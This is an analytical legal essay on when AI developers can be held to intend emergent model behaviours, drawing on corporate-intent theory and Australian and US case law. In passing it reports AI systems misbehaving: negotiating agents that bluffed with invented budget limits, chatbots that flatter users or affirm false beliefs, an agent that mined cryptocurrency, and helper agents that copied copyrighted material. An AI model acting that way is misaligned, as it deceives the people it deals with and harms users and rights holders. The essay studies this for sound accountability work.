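Gervais and Nay avoid this difficulty by treating intent as a legal tool that serves different purposes in different areas of law. In contract law it separates binding agreements from casual remarks, in criminal law it helps measure blame, and in tort law it identifies conduct that justifies broader liability. On this view, courts should ask whether treating a behavior as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule in question.

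On this view, a deliberate design choice can take the place of an intent to harm. Gervais and Nay imagine a company that programs a chatbot to maximize session time, which the chatbot does by exploiting users' emotional vulnerabilities. They call the resulting harm "the successful execution of the design goal".

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to test whether AI agents show the patterns of conduct that courts use to infer intent in people. In one, an agent had to build a working server with a login system while the environment kept breaking. Software it needed was missing, it lacked permission to use files, network ports conflicted, and its settings became corrupted partway through. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures at random.

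The agent did not switch to a different goal in any of the 50 trials, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command. It finished more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than when the failures were mild, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start again with a new approach, sometimes in another programming language.

In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. The buyer's agent was told to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's agent was told to maximize revenue, protect the company's intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or script. They reached a deal every time, typically in under half the rounds allowed, and wrote terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed by inventing budget limits and cost constraints.

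The server experiment is weak evidence about emergent behavior, since an agent that sticks to its assigned task is doing what its user asked for. The bluffing is more relevant because nobody had requested it. But people often bluff in negotiations, and a model trained on human writing could easily pick up the habit. The experiments also covered only two tasks, and Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed, ran and first evaluated them with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay accept that the results do not represent all AI systems. They conclude more modestly that once tests like these have documented such behavior, developers will find it harder to say they were unaware of it.

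For deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, they propose five factors:

- how much the system initiates and plans without human control
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to trust or depend on it
- how hard its behavior is to explain, even for its designers
- how risky the setting is and how vulnerable the users are

If a court treated the conduct as intentional, the consequences would fall on the people and companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay compare this with the law on animals, which holds owners responsible without deciding what the animal intended. They add that courts have more to examine with an AI system, because people design its objectives but not a dog's.

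Some of these factors are poor evidence of what the developer intended. Gervais and Nay think the case for treating a behavior as legally significant gets stronger the further the behavior departs from the human instructions. But a wide gap usually suggests that the developer did not plan the behavior. Opacity is also poor evidence of intent. It may be fair to rule against a company that cannot explain its own product, but failing to explain a behavior doesn't show that the company wanted it. The factors make more sense as rules about who should bear the risk, which is how Gervais and Nay understand intent.

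### Reading intent from a system's features

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests where a court could look for that evidence. Its example resembles Krook's pyramid scheme: a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out helper programs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The paper proposes that the court treat the system as if it had a kind of agency, but only to look past it to the people whose choices shaped it. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable legal fiction", unlike the corporation, a legal fiction that often shields the people behind it.

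The court would examine the system's goals as a stand-in for intent. A reward function designed to get around copyright protections would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might be evidence only of recklessness or negligence, even if it foreseeably led to addictive content.

The court would judge foresight by what the system itself could predict. Many AI products produce risk scores or log warnings about their own output. If the logs show that a way of talking to users carried a high risk of distress, the developer cannot credibly call that distress unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang would also count what a model learned from its training data, so a developer who trains on text about a risk could not claim ignorance of it. That goes too far, because a model trained on much of the internet has learned about almost every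 risk, and its developer would be treated as having foreseen almost any harm.

Safeguards would show how much care the developer took. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $100,000 filter would remove a 1% chance of a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, so a careful developer would install the filter.

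Mukherjee and Chang would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems involved affected one another and use it to divide the blame. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and damages separately.

This approach has a practical advantage, because a court can order a company to hand over its reward functions, logs and safety tests. But a reward function records what the developer wanted to encourage, so it may show nothing about an emergent behavior. In the insecure-code experiment, the training files would show a plan to produce vulnerable code but no plan to enslave humanity. If a court inferred the plan from the model's answers instead, it would attribute to the researchers an aim they never had.

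### Whether "foreseeable" just means "intended"

If a developer intends every category of harm it could have foreseen, then "intended" just means "foreseeable". Negligence law already covers foreseeable harm, so calling that harm intended would only describe it more harshly.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, makes this charge of circularity against the European Union's AI Act, citing a July 2023 draft. Krook distinguishes between what designers aim at, what they indirectly intend and what they could merely foresee. The designer of a social media feed may aim to show people interesting posts, indirectly intend to draw their attention away from other activities, and be able to foresee that some will become isolated. Krook reads the draft as treating foreseeable results, such as this isolation, as intended.

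The charge does not fit the draft very well. Under the passage Krook quotes, a provider need not intend the significant harm, as long as the harm results from a manipulative practice. That removes a requirement of intent without changing what "intent" means. The charge better fits some of Hilbert's language. Hilbert calls AI output "a composite of layered human intents", which suggests that somebody intended, at least in part, whatever the system produces.

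Hilbert replies that responsibility comes in degrees. The more specifically a developer intended an output, the more responsible it is. Without specific intent, its responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known. On this view, as in the Model Penal Code, a developer that wants flattery is more responsible than one that only knows its reward signal will produce it, and both are more responsible than one that never ran the tests. All three made deliberate choices that led to the flattery, but only the first had it as a goal.

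Gervais and Nay give a similar answer. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law, and they call this variability "a feature, not a flaw".

Grading intent answers the charge of circularity because it distinguishes developers who would otherwise look alike. But it also gives up much of what the view seemed to promise, because most emergent behaviors will fall at the lower levels, recklessness or negligence, and neither counts as intentional under the Model Penal Code. A developer can be responsible for how likely it made a behavior without having intended that behavior.

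The grade can also rise after release. A maker who learns that a die is loaded and keeps selling it is now choosing those odds. Hilbert places this decision in the last of the five layers, which covers both the duty of care after release and ratification, which means accepting an act after it has happened.

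## The view that a company intends what it knows about and keeps

On this view, an emergent behavior can begin as an accident and become intended later. What matters is what the developer does once it learns of the behavior, even if nobody planned it or saw it coming. The argument has three premises:

1. A company can know something that no single employee knows.
2. Knowing that a result will follow, and going ahead anyway, can amount to intending it.
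3. Leaving a behavior in place is something the company does.

The conclusion is that a developer can intend an emergent behavior that it knows about and keeps. It does not follow that every company with a list of known flaws intends them. That depends on whether the particular developer knew enough and had the right kind of reasons for going ahead. Each premise is open to dispute, and the next three sections examine them in turn.

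The argument needs all three premises to show that the invented chatbot company intends the behavior. Before anyone writes the memo, the tester, the engineer and the support analyst each know one fact, and only the first premise allows us to say that the company knows all three facts. After the memo, some people know everything, but none of them wants the chatbot to affirm false beliefs, so the argument needs the second premise. The company also changes nothing about the model, so the third premise is needed to treat the release as a choice to keep the behavior.

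This view assumes that a company can have knowledge and intentions of its own. Philosophers have defended that assumption since the 1970s, and some Australian judges have recently accepted a version of it.

### Decision structures

The American philosopher Peter French gave an influential defense in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is a chart of positions that shows who reports to whom and who may decide what. The second is a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that the board vote, and others come from the company's established policies.

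In French's example, three executives of Gulf Oil vote on whether the company should join a uranium cartel, after reading reports from lower-level staff. Each may also have a private reason for voting yes, such as ambition or a bribe, but that does not become Gulf's reason. French concludes that if the executives follow the proper procedure and the decision fits the company's policy, Gulf joins the cartel intentionally and for its own reasons. Like Anscombe, he relies on the point that one event can have several true descriptions, so the same vote can be described as an executive earning a bribe and as Gulf joining a cartel.

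French's account works well when somebody has put a decision to the company. If the people with authority to approve a chatbot do so by the usual procedure, the company has released it, whereas an engineer who secretly uploads an unapproved version has acted alone. The account is less useful when no policy mentions a behavior and nobody has discussed it in a meeting, as is normally the case with emergent behaviors before anyone finds them.

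French later dealt with part of this problem in an article on the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand plane on Mount Erebus in Antarctica. He argued that when a company causes harm by accident, we expect it to change the practices that led to the harm. If the company learns of the harm and changes nothing, French would hold it responsible for the original event much as if it had intended that event.

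### A committee with conflicting majorities

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require only that an agent have some representation of how things are, a goal for how they should be, and the ability to act on that representation to achieve the goal. Their simple example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A company easily meets these conditions, since it has reports, targets and staff.

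List and Pettit set further conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand the options and get evidence about them, and control which one it takes. The chatbot company meets these conditions once it has the memo. It can release the model or delay it, its staff can explain what each option would do to users, and nobody else makes the decision.

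List and Pettit use a problem called the discursive dilemma to argue that a company's judgments are not just those of its members. Legal scholars first noticed a version of it in courts with several judges, but it can arise in any group that votes on connected questions.

A release committee might have three members. The researcher believes the test results and knows of a fix. The engineer also believes the results but thinks no available fix would work. The product manager thinks a fix would be easy but attributes the results to a faulty test. They vote on two claims, that the results are correct and that a workable fix is available, and each member accepts the conclusion only if he or she accepts both.

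| | The behavior is real | We could remove it | We would be keeping a real behavior that we could remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Product manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee concludes, by two votes to one each time, that the behavior is real, that the company could remove it, and that the company would not be keeping a real behavior it could remove. These three conclusions are inconsistent, though each member's own votes are consistent.

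The company has to give something up. It can accept the votes on the two claims and conclude that it is keeping a removable behavior, although two of its three members deny this. Or it can vote only on the conclusion, reject it, and withdraw one of the two claims, but it could then not record the behavior as both confirmed and fixable. It could also let one member decide everything, or order more tests and hope somebody changes their mind.

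List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers to connected questions like these if it must work for any combination of consistent opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle each claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim. A company that wants to be consistent therefore cannot always let its view on a question follow its members' views on that question.

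The conflict is not especially rare. If three members each decide the two claims by separate coin tosses, six of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes produce the dilemma, or about 9%. The figure approaches 25% as the committee grows. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

The dilemma supports the first premise because it shows how a company can hold a view that most of its members reject. But in this example the researcher shares the company's view, so it doesn't show that a company can know something none of its members know. That could happen if one team established whether the behavior is real, another established whether it can be fixed, and no one read both findings. Some US courts would combine the two findings under the collective knowledge doctrine.

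The example also exposes a weakness, which is that the company's view can change with how it counts votes, even when the same three people hold the same opinions. A company that feared a lawsuit might prefer to vote only on the conclusion, so that no record shows it accepting both claims. French's recognition rules help because, if company policy requires separate findings on whether a behavior is real and whether a fix exists, the company cannot fairly ignore those findings when it dislikes the conclusion they support.

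### Systems intentionality

Companies settle most matters by routine, without a vote. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Elise Bant (2025), a law professor at the University of Western Australia, sets out a legal theory that looks for a company's state of mind in those routines. She calls it systems intentionality. A company has no brain, so it has to act through systems, policies and practices that coordinate people and machines. Bant argues that these systems both reveal and constitute the company's state of mind.

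Bant distinguishes between general and specific intention. A company that runs a system always has a general intention to do what the system does, because nobody coordinates a system's many steps by accident. A court should examine the system from the outside to decide whether the company also has a specific intention to produce a certain result.

Bant illustrates this with a cook. Anyone who watches the cook follow a cake recipe can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing or a resentful helper adds the flour in the false belief that this will ruin the cake. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, Bant would start from the recipe the cook actually followed, which looks like a pancake recipe, and would leave it to the cook to prove a mistake. A broken food processor might be enough to prove it. But if the cook keeps producing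 pancakes and never changes the recipe, Bant thinks the conclusion that the cook means to make them becomes "irresistible".

Bant's theory is relevant to all three premises. Bant presumes that a company knows the critical features of its own systems, even if no employee knows them all, because a complicated system is unlikely to work by luck. Under the theory, a recurring result is evidence that the company intends it. A missing step can also be a design choice, so a company's failure to check or correct something is part of its conduct.

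Ordinarily, a person who accuses a company of intending harm must prove the intent. Under Bant's theory, once the accuser has shown how the system works, the company has to explain why the result was a mistake. This seems fair for a routine that the company wrote and has run for years, but it is harder to justify for a system whose results surprised the people who built it.

### The Captain Cook College case

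Two judges of the High Court of Australia drew on Bant's work in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a company that traded as Captain Cook College. The college sold online diplomas for fees that at times ranged from 13,000 to 20,000 Australian dollars. The government paid the fees, and each student then owed it that amount plus 20%. Students incurred the debt for each unit only if they were still enrolled on a cut-off date two weeks after the unit began. Outside recruiters earned a commission of 20% of the fee for each student who was still enrolled on that date.

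This gave recruiters a reason to sign up people who could not do the course or did not understand the debt. The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned applicants about 48 hours after they applied, without the recruiter present, to check that they understood the cost and were suitable. Staff also withdrew students who did not take part online and could not be reached before the cut-off date. About half of the recruited students left before that date, mostly because of the second safeguard.

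By mid-2015 enrollments were falling and recruiters were complaining that the process was too difficult. In September the college dropped both safeguards. The phone call now took place with the recruiter present, and staff stopped withdrawing inactive students. Monthly revenue rose from about $326,000 in August to $18.9 million in December. By October only 24% of students were leaving before the cut-off date, so about 76% were going into debt, up from 50%. Of the roughly 6,000 people who enrolled between early September and mid-December and passed the first cut-off date, 86.5% never opened the online learning system.

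Australia's consumer regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct, and the college responded that it had not intended the risks to materialize. *High Court confirms officers' liability in corporate wrongdoing*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, reports that the court rejected the argument that the regulator had to prove such an intention. Justices Michelle Gordon and James Edelman found that the college did have that intention.

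Gordon wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems" and cited Bant for the theory. The college knew that its safeguards worked. An audit of a partner's online campus, which did not withdraw inactive students, had found that 85% of those who passed the cut-off date never used the learning system. Three weeks before the college removed its two safeguards, a manager had written to the chief executive urging him to keep them. Gordon concluded that the college removed them to increase its profit, and that the harmful enrollments were "anticipated and intended".

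Edelman reached the same result with a narrower idea of intention. For him, to intend something is to choose it as an end or as a means to an end. Foreseeing a result, even as inevitable, is only evidence that someone chose it. He accepted that the college did not want unsuitable students for their own sake, but found that it had chosen them as a means to profit. The regulator did not have to show that any individual had made that choice, because the revised enrollment system embodied it.

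Edelman's reasoning supports the conclusion of the three-premise argument but not its second premise. On his account, the college intended the enrollments because it made its money from them, and merely knowing about them would not have been enough.

It is uncertain how much authority the theory now has. Bant describes the court's endorsement as partial, though she thinks two more of the seven judges arguably agreed with Gordon's analysis. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong counts the same two as supporters and argues that English courts have begun to reason similarly, without saying so, when deciding whether a parent company owes a duty of care for harm connected with its subsidiaries. But the Australian statute expressly covers "a system of conduct", which many laws do not. And if the regulator did not need to prove intention, the judges' remarks about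 it were arguably not essential to the outcome.

### Training pipelines, release rules and behavior policies

Krook proposes extending systems intentionality to AI developers. In his view, the harm an AI agent does often comes from the whole development process, perhaps from poor data, too little testing or missing safeguards, and no one person intends or foresees it. He would attribute a reckless state of mind to a company with a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no process for testing its product. He accepts that this would require changes to civil and criminal law.

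Krook's proposal stops at recklessness, which is the right level for a company that never checks for problems. Bant describes a similar, earlier Australian case, in which a college called Empower used untrained recruiters on commission and had no process to make sure they obeyed consumer law. The regulator did not allege that any officer knew of specific misconduct. The judge found "a callous indifference" to consumer protection, which Bant thinks was probably a form of recklessness. Captain Cook College went further, because it had built safeguards, seen them work and then removed them. A developer that has measured a behavior and knows how to reduce it is closer to Captain Cook College than to Empower.

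In a training pipeline, the nearest thing to Bant's recipe is the reward signal and the training data. A developer chooses both, so it is reasonable to presume that the developer knows what they are. But a recipe lists the steps that turn batter into pancakes, whereas a reward signal can lead to flattery without specifying it. Bant writes that code has no autonomy in making decisions, and that a court can read a company's choices from a program's default settings and guiding parameters. That is true of how much weight a developer gives to accuracy and user ratings, but less so of the billions of numbers that training produces, which no one chose individually and no one can easily read. The presumption of knowledge should therefore cover an emergent behavior only after the developer has found it, or has seen enough to know where to look. A developer that then trains the next model with the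 same reward signal and gets the same behavior is much more like the cook who keeps making pancakes.

Release rules offer better evidence, because people write them with particular behaviors in mind. Suppose the chatbot company blocks any model that affirms false beliefs in more than 1% of long conversations. A new model does so in 2%, and the company raises the limit to 3% to launch on time. Much like the college, the company has removed a working safeguard because it stood in the way of revenue. A company whose limit had always been 3% would also release the model knowing the rate, but its rule would be weaker evidence of its reasons, because it might have set the limit before it had any commercial reason to want a high one.

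A company may also not follow its written rule. Edelman wrote of systems built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Bant worries that this is too narrow, because executives could protect the company by staying ignorant of a long-standing practice. If a developer's staff waive the 1% limit whenever a launch is due, and nobody objects, Bant would treat that practice as the company's real rule.

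Some developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec for ChatGPT, which Krook mentions. A developer could cite such a document to show that it does not want its chatbot to flatter people. The High Court of Australia dealt with similar evidence. Captain Cook College still had a phone call and a complaints procedure after the change, and Edelman took these as signs that it did not seek misconduct by recruiters as an end in itself. They did not show that it had rejected the misconduct as a means. Similarly, a written policy against flattery is good evidence that the developer does not value flattery for its own sake, but weak evidence about what the developer does when flattery is profitable.

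A court would therefore want to see more than the published policy. Gordon's list of useful evidence includes staff testimony, criteria for pay and promotion, complaint procedures, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. An AI developer has all of these. If a product team's bonuses depended on how long users stayed in conversation, for example, the bonus criteria might be better evidence of the company's intent than any statement about honesty.

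### Whether a company's intention is only shorthand

Many people doubt that a company literally thinks anything. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the group's members. On this view, "The company knows that its chatbot flatters people" means something like "most of the staff concerned know it", and is false if none of them do.

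The release committee example is the best reply to Quinton's version of the objection. When the company takes the votes on the two claims as final, it holds a view that most of the committee rejects, so "the company believes it" cannot just mean "most of them believe it". Edelman makes a similar argument using Australian football, where a team can score a point because an opponent knocked the ball through the posts, even though none of the team's own players scored. He adds that employees may defer to a policy without intending the result themselves.

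A skeptic can fall back on the weaker claim that the committee's view depends entirely on how its members voted and which procedure they used, so there is no need to suppose the committee has a mind of its own. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend on what its members think and do. Edelman himself calls a corporation "a construct" and would apply intention to its system as though the system were a natural person. Conceding this does little damage to the argument, because a court can attribute knowledge to a company under a clear rule without believing that the company is conscious.

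The Australian case never tested the theory on a company in which no individual had the relevant knowledge. Blake Wills, an executive of the parent company who later became the college's acting chief executive, helped drive the changes. The trial judge found that Wills knew of both risks and knew that abolishing the withdrawals would leave more students with debts for courses that did them no good. The High Court of Australia upheld his personal liability, and Edelman found that Wills, too, intended the means by which the college raised its profit. A court could therefore have found the same knowledge and intention in an individual. A claim that an AI developer intends a behavior that no employee fully understands would go well beyond what the judges had to decide.

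### Whether shipping a flaw means wanting it

Software companies routinely release products with lists of known bugs because fixing every bug would take too long or because a fix might break something else. A rule that allows a release with minor known flaws sets a standard for when a product is good enough, and it would be strange to read it as a plan to have the flaws.

Edelman answers that a person can intend something without wanting it in the emotional sense. A man who boards a plane from London to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. Someone who burns down an enemy's house out of spite does it intentionally, even if he regrets the loss of a fine building. A developer that dislikes its model's flattery can likewise intend it, as long as the developer keeps the flattery for the benefits it brings.

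One way to apply this view is to ask whether the company's plan would still work without the behavior. Captain Cook College claimed over $46 million for students from those months who never opened the learning system, so it would have lost much of its new income if its enrollment system had enrolled only people who wanted to study. The developer of the AI agent that mined cryptocurrency would have lost nothing if the agent had stopped mining.

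Whether the chatbot company intends the flattery may depend on the result of an experiment. Suppose it tests a version that no longer affirms false beliefs and finds that users return 5% less often. If it keeps the old version to keep users coming back, it has chosen the flattery as a means. Suppose instead that users return just as often, but the new version gives worse answers to medical questions. If the company keeps the old version for its medical answers, the flattery is only a drawback that it accepts. The company knows the same thing about the flattery in both cases, but on Edelman's account it intends the flattery only in the first.

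Bant would probably go further, since she treats a result that keeps recurring without correction as strong evidence of intention. The evidence is strong when correction would be easy. But a cook whose old oven burns the edges of every cake, and who cannot afford a new one, knows the next cake will have burnt edges and bakes it anyway because people need to eat. The repetition rules out a mistake, but it does not show that the burnt edges serve any purpose. They count as intended only if intending a result includes accepting it as a side effect that is certain to occur.

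## Whether a company knows what its employees know only in parts

American courts have had to decide whether a company can know something that none of its employees knows. Some apply the collective knowledge doctrine, which treats the company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals.

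### The Bank of New England case

Federal rules required banks to report, within 15 days, any cash transaction of more than $10,000. James McDonough, a customer of the bank's Prudential branch, withdrew large sums several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

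The bank argued that the rules did not clearly cover a withdrawal made with several small checks. The judges answered that the duty to report depended on the amount of cash that changed hands. The harder issue was whether the bank had acted willfully, which required that it knew about this duty and specifically intended to break the law.

The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew about the duty if any one employee had learned of it at work, or if several employees each knew part of the requirement and together knew all of it. If employees A, B and C each know one facet of it, the judge said, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit disagreed. Large companies divide their work into small pieces, and the judges thought a company should not be able to plead innocence because no single person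 had seen how the pieces fit together.

The judge dealt with intent separately. The jury could find that the bank acted willfully if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. On indifference, jurors were to consider how the bank informed its staff of the law, checked that they followed it, and responded to warnings.

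### How far the conviction depended on adding

The prosecution had evidence that the branch's two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, each knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the filing rules. An auditor had talked to them about the duty to report multiple transactions, and a May 1983 memo on the subject went to all head tellers and branch managers. A former teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

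Nobody had to piece together the withdrawals either, because each one went through a single teller. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay on how companies regulate themselves, Elliott writes that McDonough used a different teller for each amount, so no teller learned the total. That would have been a much better example of divided knowledge, but it is not what the court's opinion describes.

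Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the court seems to have relied on Murphy's own knowledge and intent, and therefore on ordinary respondeat superior. But the testimony about Murphy's choice concerned only one withdrawal, so this reading explains the other 30 less well. The jury also acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank break the law. The jury may instead have relied on the bank's indifference. Employees thought the withdrawals were odd, guessed that McDonough was a bookie, and suspected that he was trying to avoid the reports. The First Circuit held that failing even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable could amount to flagrant indifference.

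Either way, the case only weakly supports the claim that a company can know what no single employee knows. The court strongly endorsed the rule, but the prosecution could probably have won without it.

### Three ways for a group to know something

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, helps separate the several meanings of "the company knows." In this field, a person knows a claim if it is true in every situation the person cannot rule out. In the weakest ordinary sense, a group knows a claim if some member knows it. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim follows from its members' combined knowledge. It has common knowledge of the claim if every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end.

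In a group of *n* members, let *R*₁ be the set of situations that the first member cannot rule out, *R*₂ the set for the second, and so on up to *R*ₙ. The group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every situation in the intersection *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ, which is the set of situations that no member can rule out.

At the invented chatbot company, the tester knows about the 2% rate, the engineer knows that the reward signal will stay the same, and the support analyst knows who has the longest conversations. Each of these three claims could be true or false, which makes eight possible combinations. If each employee knows only that one claim is true, each can rule out four combinations. The only combination that none of them can rule out is the one in which all three claims are true. The company therefore has distributed knowledge of the danger before anyone writes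 the memo, even though no employee knows about it.

| | Does someone know all three facts? | Is there distributed knowledge? | Is there common knowledge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the memo | No | Yes | No |
| After one employee writes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| After the release team reads it aloud together | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the team |

Emailing the memo would not create common knowledge, because a manager who has read it may not know whether a colleague has opened it. A meeting removes that doubt, so if the team then approves the release, nobody on it can say they assumed the others didn't know.

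The collective knowledge doctrine adds little once the memo exists. The memo's author knows all three facts and learned them at work, so a court could usually attribute that knowledge to the company under ordinary rules. The doctrine matters most before the memo is written, but applying it then also seems least fair.

It seems unfair to say that a company knows whatever its employees know only in parts, because this distributed knowledge includes everything they could work out if they shared all they knew and reasoned perfectly. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses developed the idea in the 1980s to analyze networks of computers, which can exchange data quickly and reliably, whereas employees of a large company may never meet. Between them, the employees have distributed knowledge of a huge number of things that nobody has ever thought about.

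### Scraps of innocent knowledge

In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected a jury instruction that came close to this idea. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired Science Applications, an engineering company, to advise on possible rules for recycling radioactive material. The company promised to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose any that arose. It also worked for two companies involved in cleaning up a government site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where some of the contaminated material was due to be recycled. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment.

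The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that the company had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the court entered a judgment of about $6.5 million.

The appeals court threw out the False Claims Act part of the judgment and sent it back for a new trial. Under the jury instruction, jurors could find that the company acted knowingly even if no one there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court called this "negligence or mistake by another name". Quoting an earlier decision, it objected to proving fault from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by people who might never have been in contact.

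The D.C. Circuit also thought this statute did not need the doctrine. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company cannot escape liability by organizing itself to avoid learning the truth. There was evidence that some employees knew about both the conflict rules and the outside work. A jury could have found the company liable on that evidence alone, but the court could not be sure that this jury had done so.

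The two appeals courts disagree more about the rule than about how such cases should end. In both cases there was evidence against particular employees, and both courts were willing to hold a company responsible for ignoring what it should have investigated. They would probably disagree about the chatbot company before the memo. Under the instruction in the Boston case, a jury could find that the company knew about the danger, while the D.C. Circuit would see three people who each did their own job and a failure to communicate.

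### The PG&E ruling

One way to limit the doctrine is to apply it only where the law requires a company to do something with the information it has. In September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. Prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with knowingly and willfully violating pipeline safety rules, for example by failing to keep accurate records and to test lines. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the indictment because the prosecutor had told the grand jury that the company could act willfully through its employees' combined actions, even if no single employee did.

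The court refused in December 2015. *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) quotes the central passage, which relies on PG&E's legal duty to follow the safety rules. If what its employees knew showed that PG&E was failing in that duty, the company could be said to have willfully disregarded it. The court followed a 1974 case about a trucking company that did nothing even though its employees collectively knew it was breaking driver safety rules.

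A legal duty makes it fairer to add together what different employees know, because the company can tell in advance which facts it needs to connect. Suppose people in one office know that a pipeline has no record of a pressure test, and people in another know that the company plans to raise the pressure in it. A company with a duty to assess threats to its pipelines has a clear reason to connect the two facts. But a duty can't be the whole explanation, since Science Applications also had a contractual duty to disclose conflicts. Nyquist and colleagues point to two other features of the cases that the PG&E court relied on: "willful" could mean plain indifference to a rule, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard rather than an innocent mistake.

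Accounts of the PG&E trial contradict each other. Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) reports that the government did not establish that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Solow, in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, writes that the judge allowed the jury to find willfulness based on the company's legal duty. Nyquist and colleagues, however, cite the judge's final instruction by number and say it allowed the jury to find that PG&E acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Their account is more specific and probably right.

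The jury convicted PG&E in August 2016 of five safety violations and of obstructing the federal investigation. According to the Department of Justice, the evidence showed that the company willfully failed to fix problems with its records between 2007 and 2010. If the jury had to find that an employee acted willfully, the conviction rests on the ordinary rule, and the 2015 ruling shows only that one trial court let the broader theory survive an early challenge.

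### Why courts rarely add up intent

Courts that combine what a company's employees know usually refuse to combine their intent. In a 1990 case against LBS Bank, a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees but held that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". An appeals court in Massachusetts has approved this collective knowledge doctrine for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for those that require intent or recklessness. The D.C. Circuit has said that several employees' careless acts do not combine into a wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 tobacco case, it also doubted that a company intends to defraud people just because its public statements contradict what its employees collectively know.

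In 2016, the judge in the FedEx prosecution refused to dismiss the charges over grand jury instructions that, according to FedEx, had let jurors combine several employees' states of mind to find intent. The case looked for a time like an exception, but the judge had found that FedEx had not shown that the instructions let jurors combine anything beyond knowledge. The case ended before the final instructions to the trial jury had to be settled.

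According to Crudo and Schalkwyk, the difference is that having enough knowledge is a matter of quantity, while having the right intent is a matter of quality. Facts that different people know can together reveal another fact, but aims do not combine like this. At the chatbot company, the tester wants accurate measurements, the engineer wants to release on time, and the analyst wants to help customers. Combining these aims does not produce an aim of affirming people's false beliefs.

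This is a problem for the argument that a developer intends what it knows about and keeps. The argument's first premise allows a company to know something by adding together what its employees know, and its second allows that knowledge to count as intent. If both applied to the chatbot company before the memo, the company could intend a result that none of its employees knew about or wanted. That is very close to the collective intent that most courts reject. The argument is much stronger when at least one person has put the facts together.

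Federal prosecutors have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, two senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only when they could also charge an individual. One of them, Matthew Galeotti, said the department did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge. Nyquist and colleagues expect this to make little practical difference, because the doctrine was already narrow.

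### Diamantis's functional test

In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) argues that the law has overlooked the difference between information and knowledge. Suppose someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have at least five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. Respondeat superior treats information scattered among employees as if the company knew none of it, while the collective knowledge doctrine risks treating all of it as known.

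The example also shows a limit of the logical definition. In standard epistemic logic, people know everything that follows from what they know, so anyone who knows the three amounts already knows the total. Real people and companies have to add the amounts to find the total.

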